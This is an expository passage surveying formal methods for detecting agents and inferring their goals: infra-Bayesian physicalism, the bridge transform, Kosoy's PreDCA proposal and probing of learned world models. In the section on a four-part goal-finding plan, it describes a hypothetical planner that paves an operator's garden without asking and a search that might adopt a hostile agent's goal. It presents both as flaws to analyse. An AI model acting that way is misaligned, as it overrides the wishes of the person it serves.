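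Counting only the smallest systems would remove the air, but it could also remove whole minds. Suppose the people of China act out the workings of a brain by telephone, and the result is a collective mind. Counting only the citizens would leave out the collective mind, and vice versa. It is also unclear whether China without one inessential citizen would be yet another mind.

Tomasik is more hopeful about a rule that describes each kind of experience as a pattern of processing and counts only the smallest regions that contain the pattern. But the number of patterns may be astronomical. For now he counts the most salient individuals at each level of organization, which he admits is a makeshift solution.

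Another option is to give more weight to regions with shorter descriptions, as the Solomonoff mixture does with programs. A woman plus a particular pocket of air would then count for less than the woman alone, because the combination takes more bits to describe, and the total weight would stay finite. But a shopkeeper near the grid's origin would also count for more than one whose location takes longer to describe, which a utilitarian would find hard to accept.

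Without such weights, the total may be infinite, because on an infinite grid even a single thermostat belongs to infinitely many finite regions. Oesterheld acknowledges that his sum can diverge, and proposes comparing two histories by subtracting the welfare of one from that of the other in each region, then adding the differences. This works if one thermostat is better off in the first history and nothing else changes. If a second thermostat is worse off in that history, there are infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative differences, and the result depends on the order in which we add them. Oesterheld accepts that some histories may be impossible to compare.

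### What would a rational chooser choose?

The posteriors depend on the priors, which Oesterheld calls ultimately subjective. If we raise the prior of the constant utility in the two-cell example from 0.5 to 0.9 and divide the rest equally, the probability that the thermostat's goal is 2.5 degrees falls from 61% to 16%.

The likelihoods depend on a theory of rational choice, and the theories disagree. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected him to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, so it recommends taking both boxes, because the player can't change what the predictor has already done. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates, and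 recommends leaving the thousand dollars, since people who do so usually find the million. Whether a structure that leaves the thousand is a good choice for someone who wants money therefore depends on the theory. Oesterheld says that specifying the likelihood seems to require settling what rational choice is.

We also have to decide what the chooser knows. Suppose a woman is looking for her keys in the wrong drawer. A chooser who knew where the keys were and wanted her to find them would have given her a brain that remembered their location. If the chooser knows only what she knows, her search makes sense, but then we need to know her beliefs before we can infer her goals.

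The idea of a chooser causes a different problem with tools, because the formula may credit a tool with its maker's goals. Someone who wants milk might put a "buy milk" note on a fridge, so the formula may treat the note as wanting milk. If a campaigner prints 1,000 posters, his preference may count 1,001 times, even before we include overlapping regions. The maker's purpose can also conflict with the interests of what he makes. Farmers have bred chickens to gain weight quickly, and someone who wanted cheap meat might well have chosen such a bird, so the formula could credit the chicken with wanting to be meat.

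Oesterheld deliberately equates purpose and intention, citing Dennett, and argues that other criteria for moral standing, such as life or consciousness, are very difficult to define for physical systems. Pointing to the note's low likelihood doesn't help his case, because the forgetful woman's likelihood is low for the same reason. A chooser who could fill the space on the fridge with anything would put milk there instead of a note, and wouldn't make a forgetful woman to find some keys. If we restrict the chooser to things that somebody could realistically make or breed, both the woman and the note become sensible choices again.

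In a 2018 follow-up, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld says that assuming rationality works well enough for inferring preferences to avoid immediate refutation, but seems to fail for inferring beliefs. He bases an agent's happiness on how well its goals are going in the histories that could contain its exact physical structure. But if a woman's body contains clear signs of an undiagnosed illness, the formula would treat her as if she had taken them into account. He suggests considering only the algorithm an organism implements and ignoring irrelevant physical details. This might also help with overlapping regions, since a woman and the same woman plus a pocket of air presumably implement the same algorithm. However, it requires determining which algorithms a physical system implements, which Oesterheld acknowledges is difficult.

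## Finding which programs a universe runs

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a method for telling which algorithms a physical system implements, a step that Oesterheld had left open. They called their theory infra-Bayesian physicalism. They consider programs one at a time and ask whether the universe runs each one, rather than searching the world's state for a region that behaves like an agent. If a program is running, they then ask whether it is an agent.

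Kosoy and Appel began with a problem about learning. Physics describes fields and particles, but a robot observes pixels. To predict its pixels from physics, the robot also needs a program that extracts them from the physical state. Kosoy calls such a program a bridge rule, and in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she argued that bridge rules distort a learner's judgement of what is simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera. "Every pixel is black" describes the camera's output very briefly, so a learner like AIXI gives significant weight to the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes at that moment. In terms of particles, a covered camera is a complicated event, and a law of nature that depended on it would be absurd.

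Kosoy and Appel therefore want hypotheses that describe the world from outside, without giving any point of view a special status. The learner finds its own place in such a world by searching for its source code, and it can search for other agents' source code in the same way.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

The method needs what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which a single probability can't express. For example, a woman may know only that the chance of rain is between 0 and 15%, with no reason to prefer one number in that range to another. We can represent her uncertainty by the set of all probability distributions that she can't rule out. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

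An infra-Bayesian agent calculates the expected loss of each action under every distribution in the set and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. (A loss is a utility with the sign reversed.) If carrying the umbrella has a loss of 1 and getting soaked has a loss of 10, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of up to 1.5, so the agent takes it. If the agent had used only the midpoint, a 7.5% chance of rain, the expected loss would have been 0.75 and it would have left the umbrella at home.

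Kosoy told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners whose hypotheses don't include the true one. Suppose a learner receives one bit a day. The even-day bits follow a rule it could discover, and the odd-day bits come from a source it doesn't understand. A Bayesian might treat the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses. If two-thirds of them are zeros, all its hypotheses are false, and it may fail to learn even the rule for the even days. An infra-Bayesian learner can use the hypothesis "the even-day bits follow this rule and the odd-day bits could do anything", which is a set of distributions and can be true. An agent inside the world it is learning about always lacks a complete true hypothesis, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

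Kosoy and Appel also use distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, which they call contributions. We get one by removing some possibilities from a distribution without rescaling the rest. The removed possibilities then add nothing to the expected loss.

### Linking programs to the physical state

A computational universe, y, assigns an output to every program on a finite list. One program with a one-bit output gives two computational universes, and ten such programs give 1,024. Γ (gamma) is the set of all computational universes for the list. Some programs never halt, but we can still assign them an output because nothing physical could ever contradict it. Φ (phi) is the set of possible physical states or histories. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

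A hypothesis Θ (theta) is a joint belief about the two, expressed as a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state. The hypothesis has to include the link between them. For example, somebody who runs a program on her laptop may not know its output or the number that will appear on her screen, but she knows that they will match.

On this account, the universe runs a program when the physical state carries information about the program's output. To check, we suppose first that the program outputs 0 and then that it outputs 1, and compare what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world each time. A rock doesn't run the thermostat's program, however we relabel the rock's states, because those states would have been the same whatever the program output.

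*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Ogren's revision of the theory, illustrates how little it takes to run a computation. A universe computes 7 × 9 if someone works it out in their head or on a calculator, or even if someone lays out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The grid carries the information without anything we would normally call computing. The bridge transform doesn't distinguish deliberating from looking up the result, so a stored table of the shopkeeper's movements should also count as running her program, if the hypothesis implies that a different output would have meant a different entry.

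### The bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item, α (alpha), to each pair of y and x. α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs a program if the physical state determines the program's output, meaning that every member of α gives the same output for it. A state can also determine part of an output, such as its first digit.

To decide which combinations of y, α and x a hypothesis supports, we take a proposed contribution over them and change the outputs in y, keeping α and x fixed. We then discard every case where the new outputs are no longer in α. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains, whichever change we make. If a physical state carries no information about an output, the hypothesis must allow the same state with the opposite output.

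In symbols, a contribution θ belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives probability only to triples (y, α, x) in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr[ χ · (s × id × id)∗ θ ] is in Θ.

Here (s × id × id)∗ replaces y by s(y) and keeps α and x, and χ deletes the triples in which s(y) is not in α. Then pr drops α so that we can compare the result with Θ.

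An example with one program and one lamp shows what the conditions do. We have complete Knightian uncertainty about whether the program outputs 0 or 1. Given the output, the hypothesis assigns these probabilities to the lamp's state.

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Most that "not run" can receive | 0.4 | 0.1 |

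Suppose the output is 0, and we want to give as much probability as possible to the universe not running the program. The lamp is lit with probability 0.9, so "lit and not run" can get at most 0.9. The second condition lets us change the output to 1 in these cases, and the hypothesis allows a lit lamp with output 1 only 0.4 of the time, so the limit drops to 0.4. For the dark lamp, the limit is the smaller of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.1. The total is 0.5.

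The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that for a single one-bit program,

upper probability of "not run" = 1 − total variation distance.

We can model the lamp as controlled by a fair coin toss. On heads, it lights up 80% of the time, whatever the program outputs. On tails, it shows the output exactly, lit for 0 and dark for 1. This reproduces both rows of the table, and the universe needs to run the program only on tails. The upper probability of "not run" would be 1 if the two distributions were identical and 0 if they had no outcome in common.

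### Why one distribution is not enough

The transform is nearly useless with an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. Suppose the lamp ignores the program, but we replace our Knightian uncertainty about the output with a fifty-fifty belief. If we give some probability to "output 0 and not run", we have to be able to change those zeros to ones. The hypothesis doesn't allow this, because it would raise the probability of output 1 above one half. In every contribution that adds up to 1, the universe therefore runs the program, even though the program affects nothing.

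Contributions that add up to less can still avoid this conclusion, but they lose most of their probability. For one fair bit, "not run" can receive at most 0.5. For ten independent fair bits, the claim that the lamp carries no information about any of them can receive at most 1/1,024. If a hypothesis is already certain of a program's output, as with 2 + 2, it leaves no probability for "not run", so every universe runs that program.

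Even with Knightian uncertainty, the transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In the lamp example, the upper probability of "not run" is 0.5, but that of "run" is 1. If a triple with a large α passes the test, the same triple with a smaller α also passes, because the second condition then deletes more cases.

Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world may leave out detail. A description in terms of tennis balls omits the bacteria on them, and something smaller than quantum fields might be computing things we know nothing about. They want a more detailed description to narrow down the earlier answer without contradicting it. A detector built on the transform could confirm that the simulated city runs the shopkeeper's program, but it couldn't confirm that a pebble runs no one's program.

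### From a running program to an agent

In this framework, a candidate agent is a program G that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Suppose G could lift its left or right hand on entering a red room. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand G chooses, then the universe runs G on the input "red room", and the agent exists there and sees red. The framework locates the agent by its source code instead of by a bridge rule.

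We can then measure how well G does. The earlier version of g required someone to know where the candidate's inputs and outputs were in the world. Physicalist g instead takes the program and a prior ζ (zeta) over hypotheses:

g(G) = −log₂ Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(G∗) ].

Here G∗ is the policy that G actually follows, π is a policy drawn at random, and L is the worst-case expected loss when a policy replaces G's own. As before, g is a rarity in bits. If we don't know the goal, we can search for one and subtract its length.

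Replacing G's policy with π means keeping only the computational universes in which G's outputs agree with π, then working out what the hypothesis implies about the physical world in those universes. This doesn't edit a particular machine, so if G runs in two places, the replacement affects both.

The thermostat gives the same answer as it did with a marked interface. Suppose the program responds only to the current temperature, its outputs are uncertain, and the physical state is the ten-step run of temperatures. The run 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on could have happened only if the program heats at 0, 1 and 2 and cools at 3. The run doesn't determine what the program would do at 4, so the universe runs the program on four inputs. If we choose a policy by coin tosses, one in 16 stays as close to 2.5 degrees, so g is 4 bits. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that, under suitable conditions,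 the physicalist loss equals the usual one when a hypothesis describes an ordinary agent with a marked interface.

The same should hold for the shorter version of the program, which has no heater or controller. "Add 1 at 2 or below" and "heat at 2 or below" match at every temperature, so a run that reveals one reveals the other. If the hypothesis includes this match, the bridge transform finds the controller even after a compiler has merged it with the rest of the code.

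Kosoy and Appel limit the replacement in two ways. First, it applies to what a program does after a given history only if the universe also ran the program at every earlier point in that history, and the actions in the history are ones the program would have taken. It therefore doesn't apply when somebody runs the shopkeeper's program on invented memories. Without this limit, an agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn anything. Second, if the agent can use an outside computer, as the shopkeeper might use a calculator, the replacement applies only while the computer returns correct results.

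Kosoy later added a requirement for recognizing agents. If the shopkeeper's history includes her calculator computing 7 × 9, the universe must actually contain that information. The test is now less purely behavioural, because the policy includes the calculations an agent asks for as well as its visible actions. Kosoy isn't sure the requirement is strong enough, because the information might exist somewhere with no causal connection to what the shopkeeper saw on the display.

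### Copies and near-copies

In Kosoy's theory, the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, so the number of copies of an agent has no meaning. She explained why to Filan with the example of an AI program running on two servers in separate rooms, which we might call two copies. If we move the servers next to each other, or replace them with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, there is no clear point at which two copies become one.

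The 1,024 computers playing chess with one program would then count only once, as would the 262,144 regions around one thermostat. But two people whose lives were exactly alike would also count only once, which not every utilitarian would accept.

But the list of running programs has its own duplicates. A universe that runs the shopkeeper's program also runs one that computes her next action and reports the opposite, because either output can be inferred from the other. It also runs endless variants of her program that add a useless step. We could treat programs as the same agent whenever their outputs determine each other, but we would then have to decide how to treat programs that differ from hers on one input in a million.

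### Precursors of an AI

In 2022, Kosoy combined the two steps in a proposal called PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"). It is meant to let an AI work out whom to help, with no reward channel for anyone to tamper with. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI first uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs. It then uses physicalist g to find which of these programs are agents and what they want.

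The detection step looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Let G now be the AI's own program. Another agent H is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy under which the universe would never have run G. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor because she could have left it off. So are her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded centuries ago. Anyone whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so the AI gains nothing by creating people whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

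The AI then has to pick out the engineer from these agents. Kosoy suggests using the size of g, the computing resources each agent has, and a rough model of human beings from neuroscience. She also suggests looking for the nearest precursor. If we randomize the engineer's actions, the AI's observations change almost immediately, and the engineer's observations respond almost as quickly to what the AI puts on the screen. With aliens, both effects would take years. The AI then pursues what the chosen precursor wants, or some combination of what they want if there are several.

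Kosoy admits that she has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier and that the definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. The order of the steps is still an improvement on searching regions, because the method considers only programs that make a physical difference and doesn't have to score every set of cells in the world.

### Starting from an exact program

The proofs so far cover a finite list of programs, finitely many physical states and a limited number of time steps. Kosoy and Appel plan to extend them to infinite spaces, and Kosoy has since worked out what structure Γ would need. In infinite spaces, however, a small change can affect the verdict. If two outputs of a program affect the lamp less and less, the verdict can change from "run" to "perhaps not run" in the limit.

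Even the finite version is far too large to calculate directly. Ten one-bit programs give 1,024 computational universes, and α can be any set of them, so there are 2^1,024 possibilities, a number with 309 digits. Kosoy told Filan that how much computation good decisions require depends on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that computing them would be impossible with something like the Solomonoff mixture. Nobody has published an algorithm that takes a realistic environment program and lists the agents it runs.

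A more basic difficulty arises when we start from an exact environment program. The program already determines everything the thermostat does, so the corresponding hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the controller's actual outputs. Supposing that the controller had cooled at 2 degrees then rules out every possibility, so the hypothesis contributes zero to the expected loss, and zero is the best possible loss. All 16 policies therefore do at least as well as the thermostat's own, and g falls from 4 bits to 0. A shopkeeper whose behaviour the program fixes completely would also have a g of 0. PreDCA has the same problem if the hypothesis already includes the engineer switching the AI on, because there is then no consistent way to ask what would have happened if she had gone home.

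Kosoy also suggests considering coarser hypotheses, which leave more facts unspecified and are only slightly longer to describe. For the thermostat, we would treat the controller's outputs as unknown and let the temperature follow from them. This fixes the example, but we have to decide which other facts should change along with the outputs. If we treat the controller's rule as unknown but keep the law that adds 1 at 2 degrees or below, the controller affects nothing and g is still zero. Kenton and colleagues' method required a similar choice between editing the heater and editing the controller.

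It is also unclear which program a human being is, because nobody has written it. Kosoy points out that a person doesn't need to know her own source code, since only whoever calculates g has to specify it. But they can choose among many candidates. One program might take light on the retina as input and return muscle movements, while another takes in words and returns decisions. Her nerves are noisy, so she wouldn't match any deterministic program exactly, and by next year she will have changed. Treating her as a program also brings back a kind of interface, because we still have to say what kind of thing her inputs and outputs are, even though we no longer have to say where they are in the world.

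The theory also limits what an agent can want, because losses depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A physicalist agent therefore can't prefer a real garden to a perfect simulation of one. Kosoy defends this as a way to avoid pointless puzzles about whether our own world is a simulation. It also gives the glider lover a goal that is defined in any universe, which is for the universe to run computations of the Game of Life with many gliders. (Kosoy has said that she posed the glider problem under the name Squark.) But plenty of people would say they care whether their grandchildren are simulated, and a detector that can't represent this preference would have to attribute a different one to them.

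### A universe that runs nothing

Under the monotonicity principle, preferences can guide an agent's choices only if running more programs is never worse under them. Kosoy describes this principle as the strangest and most controversial part of the framework. The principle holds because the bridge transform can never rule out that a program runs. The agent prepares for the worst case, so if it would prefer the universe not to run some program, it must assume the universe runs that program whatever the agent does.

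Suppose a selfish agent cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Whatever it thinks of the colours, its losses must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

Having neither experience is therefore the worst outcome, and having both is the best. More generally, for a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies never make things worse. For an agent that cares about others, no universe is worse than one that runs none of the programs it cares about.

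Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any loss function, each outcome under the transform effectively has the highest loss among all outcomes that run at least the same programs. Suppose a woman assigns a loss of 5 to a universe that runs no programs and a loss of 10 to one that runs only a program of endless torment. If torment is the only program in question, the transform raises the empty universe's loss to 10 as well. Both outcomes then have the same loss, so a woman who devotes her life to preventing the torment does no better than a random policy, and her g for this goal is zero.

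This is a serious flaw in a detector, since many people believe that some lives or worlds would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several replies. They find it most plausible that people aren't perfect physicalists, because evolution never required it. The formalism might also be wrong. Or perhaps no agent can be certain its death is final, so a person who seems to prefer death may be giving some weight to an afterlife. We could also accept the principle. None of these replies would help a detector infer the woman's goal correctly.

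Kosoy has also described a variant in which the AI treats its user as the special observer. Each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the loss can be any function of the history of those actions and observations. The variant can therefore represent a user who fears things worse than death, but the map is a bridge rule, which adds the complexity that the theory was meant to avoid.

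### Assuming that a program does not run

Ogren's April 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the monotonicity principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. The conservative transform starts from the contributions in the liberal one that leave α as large as possible, which are those where the universe runs no more than it must. It then applies every change of outputs s to them, again deleting triples in which the new y is outside α, and adds all mixtures and all smaller contributions. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

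If a lamp is always lit and the program's output is completely uncertain, the liberal transform leaves open whether the universe runs the program, while the conservative transform implies that it doesn't. The agent can now prefer that a program not run, and the woman's losses of 5 and 10 stay distinct. Selfish agents with several copies also have more freedom, since the original theory made them care only about their best-off copy.

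Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis about running programs that meets two consistency conditions. First, the true outputs must always be among those that α leaves open. Second, a program's output can be certain under a hypothesis only if the universe runs that program. One sensible consequence is that a universe that runs an alarm program only when a sensor program outputs 1 must also run the sensor program.

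The drawback is that more knowledge can now overturn an earlier conclusion. Suppose we narrow the always-lit lamp's hypothesis by fixing the program's output at 1. The hypothesis now leaves no uncertainty about the output, so under the conservative transform the universe counts as running the program, although the transform had ruled this out before and the lamp hasn't changed. The liberal transform avoids this reversal because it never ruled anything out.

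Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle was partly right, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. If so, when a conservative detector finds no agent, that result rests on a presumption that any further discovery about the physics might overturn. The presumption is sensible for most purposes, since we normally assume that a pebble isn't simulating someone's life unless we find evidence that it is.

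Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the largest remaining gap. Kosoy and Appel's original work proved no bounds on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns. Kosoy, who has since renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism, has proposed a learning criterion that focuses on mathematics. Experiments on the physical world can cause irreversible harm, but an agent can test its beliefs about programs by running them on a computer, if it can ignore the side effects. Ogren suggests that bounds on the loss during learning might also provide a rigorous definition of when an algorithm is an agent. The definition would depend on how reliably the algorithm learns to do nearly as well as possible, rather than on how few random policies could match it.

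## Applying the tests inside a learned world model

An exact environment program leaves Kosoy's test with no alternatives to compare, because it fixes everything the thermostat does. A trained neural network lets us input alternatives, but it may have learned nothing about them. Suppose we train a network to predict the temperatures in the thermostat world. It can do this perfectly by learning which temperature follows which. Even if we add the heater settings to its training data, the heater is never off at 2 degrees, so the data don't show what would happen in that case. We can still run the network with the heater off at 2 degrees, but its prediction will be a guess.

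The network's states are also harder to read than a program's. Each one is a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. The temperature may be spread over many of these numbers, and a single number may help to encode several things. A network can also predict a shopkeeper without computing her deliberations. It may store only a summary, such as "opens at nine, hates haggling". It may compute nothing about her until its input mentions her shop, so which agents we find in it can depend on the input we give it.

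### A plan with four parts

*Finding Goals in the World Model* is a plan for using the tests on such a network. It assumes a system like EfficientZero, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to search for good actions. The system should serve one person, the operator. It has four parts:

1. A world model, trained only to predict observations, keeps a vector for each time step and updates it as observations arrive.
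2. A detector called the "Agentometer", together with a program that recognizes the operator, gives a probability distribution over the policies she might be following. This includes what she would do in hypothetical situations, so the detector can use whatever the model has learned about psychology or other people.
3. The "Utiliscope" turns these policies into a distribution over her utility functions, using the formula that weighs rarity against the length of the goal. Each utility function scores sequences of the world model's vectors.
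4. An "action selector" searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest.

A toy implementation of the plan uses short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent whose interface is fixed in advance. It tries out the formula in the plan's third part but not the detector in the second, where most of the difficulty lies.

The detector has to list the computations that a network carries out, and it has to replace the operator's policy with another one and see what the network then predicts. Nobody knows how to do either. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says it is unclear, even in principle, how to make the list. The paper considers searching through parts of the network, or through pairs of regions in the space of its vectors, but admits that neither search would be practical as it stands. It also considers training the network in a way that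 forces it to represent agents recognizably. Jeremy, who co-wrote the paper, later called finding and replacing agents the key difficulty and said he now understood the reason for the bridge transform, which solves it in theory.

A reader pointed out a flaw in the last part. Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to the operator wanting her garden paved. Paving is worth 100 if she wants it and −100 if she doesn't, and leaving the garden alone is worth 0. Paving at once is therefore worth 20 on average. Asking her first is worth 60, because the system would pave only if she said yes. But if the planner keeps using today's average utility, it values paving at 20 whatever she answers. Asking is then worth only 0.6 × 20, or 12, so the system paves without asking. (The reader's example used the same odds and payoffs for putting all humans into a permanent coma, but valued doing nothing at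 −20, which makes asking worth only 4.) To avoid this, the planner has to evaluate each future using the information about her wishes that the system would have by then.

### Where to test the candidate

The operator's rarity depends on the worlds in which we compare her policy with random ones, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* doesn't settle which worlds to use. If we draw them from the model's current beliefs, she might be about to die in them. If we use a simplicity prior instead, we would mostly be testing her in unrealistic worlds.

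In theory, the first problem is milder than it sounds, because rarity depends only on how the policies rank. If the operator has a 99% chance of dying whatever she does, every policy keeps 1% of its advantage over the others, so their order doesn't change. Only certain death makes them all equal and reduces her rarity to zero. But a trained network's errors can change the ranking. If her policy would normally beat a typical random one by 0.5, a 99% chance of death reduces the difference to 0.005. Errors of 0.01 in either direction would then make the ranking mostly noise.

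The second, worse problem is that the simplest worlds dominate the ranking. A world that takes 20 bits to describe has 2^80 times the weight of one that takes 100 bits. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a lead of 10^−24 in the simpler world outweighs a lead of 1 in the other. We would be ranking the operator by her performance in something like a world with one button. The network has also learned to predict only her real surroundings, so we would have to extract her policy from the network to run this test at all.

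One could instead start the comparison from many ordinary moments in her past. The network may have stored vectors for these moments, but somebody would still have to choose which ones to use, and she would look idle on days when her shop was closed.

Random policies are also a problem, because a person whose muscles moved at random would collapse and twitch on the floor. The training data almost never show this, so the network's predictions about her would be unreliable. We could instead draw the policies from things that people really do, but that would change what rarity measures. For example, if half of all people would run the shop as well as she does, her rarity would be 1 bit.

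### Chess programs, evolution and thermometers

Even a working detector would find many candidates besides the operator. According to *Finding Goals in the World Model*, some would probably be more "intelligent" than a human being by the paper's measure and have simpler goals. Its examples are chess programs, evolution and thermometers.

In an invented example, a chess program has a rarity of 300 bits and a goal that takes 100 bits to state, so its net score is 200. The operator has a rarity of 1,500 bits, but her wishes take 1,400 bits to state, so her net score is only 100. The chess program scores higher, although the operator's success is much harder to match.

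A thermometer scores well if we treat its readings as actions and "show the air temperature" as its goal. If it has 100 marks and gives 1,000 correct readings, its rarity is about 6,600 bits when random policies choose each mark with equal probability. The figure falls to a few bits when policies are instead written in a language where "copy the input" is a short instruction, much as it did for the backwards thermostat.

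A chess program does pursue a goal, so a detector of agents should report it. It is a wrong answer only when we are looking for the person to serve. The thermometer is a wrong answer in either case. More worryingly, a search could find a simple, powerful and hostile agent, and the planner would then adopt its goal. The plan relies on the program that recognizes the operator to exclude all of these. By the plan's own account, this program may have to be very robust, though PreDCA would need less from it because PreDCA considers only the AI's precursors.

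### Goals stated in the network's terms

The simplicity prior measures a goal's length in terms of the network's vectors, which may not match our concepts. Suppose a network models a shop from camera footage. One entry of its vector might record whether the till drawer is open, while "the customers are satisfied" might be a complicated function of hundreds of entries. If the first takes 10 bits to state and the second 40, the prior makes the open drawer about a billion times more probable as the shopkeeper's goal. Satisfied customers buy things, and each sale opens the drawer, so the two goals fit the shopkeeper's behaviour about equally well and the evidence may never overcome the prior. A planner that accepted the open-drawer goal would keep the drawer open whether or not the customers were satisfied.

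*Finding Goals in the World Model* lists this problem without solving it. One reader suggested choosing the model based partly on people's opinions about how they want to be modelled. This might exclude the drawer, but the reader had not formalized the idea.

Another reader asked why the formula is necessary. If we understood a network well enough to list its agents, we could show it footage of the operator and read her preferences from whichever part became active. One of the writers replied that the list can include many computations that aren't agents, because the formula will filter them out. It measures how well a computation achieves goals, regardless of what the computation looks like, so it should work even if the network's concepts are very unlike ours. That would be an advantage only once the two missing operations exist. Experiments since then have mostly followed the reader's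 approach, choosing an agent in advance and looking for signs of it in the network.

### Decoding a label

The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit after training to predict a label from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for a given input. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that learned to predict the moves of a board game. Probes can recover what is on each square from the network's activations. They fail on a network with random weights, so the information comes from training. Researchers also changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted legal moves changed to match. This second experiment shows that the network uses the information, which the probe alone cannot show.

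Even this game has an ontology mismatch. Linear probes, the simplest kind, recovered the board accurately once researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

A learned world model can contain information that planning makes little use of. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several world models on a task called PushT. In four of them, probes for the state of the world scored 0.89 or 0.90, where 1 is a perfect prediction, yet the success rates of planning with these models ranged from 49% to 93%.

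Other work has used probes to look for goals and for other agents. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld from data without goal labels. Probes for the current subgoal were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving networks for predictions about surrounding vehicles. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a grid map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, from the language model GPT-OSS-20B, but the agent in that case is the model itself.

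We can't tell from fifty per cent decoding accuracy whether a decoded subgoal is part of a stored summary or part of a computation that works out what the agent will do next.

### A separate part for each agent

The clearest evidence for agent-like parts comes from very small worlds. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences generated by two interacting automata. Each automaton has a hidden state and produces random outputs, with probabilities that depend on that state and on the other automaton's last output. The transformer receives both automata's outputs but not their hidden states, so the best possible predictor keeps a probability distribution over each automaton's state.

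Ehrlich and colleagues prove that, if the two states start out independent, these distributions can stay separate forever. Separate distributions need far fewer dimensions than a joint one. In one experiment, automata passed messages around a ring, and each automaton had nine combinations of state and pending output. A joint distribution for five of them needs 9^5 − 1, or 59,048, dimensions, whereas five separate distributions need 40.

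The transformers learned the compact form, which keeps a separate distribution for each automaton. In the two-automaton experiment, probes recovered both distributions with scores of at least 0.992. With three or more automata, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations was within one of the number that separate distributions require.

To test whether a transformer used these distributions, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one with the distribution that a different history would have produced and left the other unchanged. They then compared the transformer's next prediction with the exact answer for that combination. On average over five training runs, the replacement closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect and a perfect one. This is good evidence of separate working parts, although the method did not work for every pair of automata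 they tried.

But these "agents" have no goals; they are devices in the sense of the Bayesian comparison. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* joint process can be described as two automata that respond to each other, so we could divide the weather from the tides in the same way. Finding separate parts in a network therefore shows that the division is useful for prediction, but we would still have to test the parts for goals.

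The separation also depends on what data the network receives. Hiding one automaton's outputs raised the number of dimensions the best predictor needed from 8 to about 22, because it could no longer treat the two memories separately. The trained transformers also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. A network's observations of a town include only some of what the residents do, so it may have no separate part for each resident.

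### Beliefs assembled on demand

Language models represent people in a less orderly way. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked it what one of them believes a container holds. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but also examined a model with 405 billion parameters.

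They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. To answer a question, it uses these marks to find the right drink and then retrieves the word. To test this, they copied activations at the last word of the prompt from one story into another. In one example, the original answer was "coffee" and the other story's answer was "tea". Copying activations from the late layers changed the answer to "tea". Copying them from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Although "beer" was not the answer to either story, it is the expected result if those layers carry the instruction "fetch the first drink". Copying the late layers changed the answer word in all 80 cases they tried, though they had chosen only stories that the model answered correctly.

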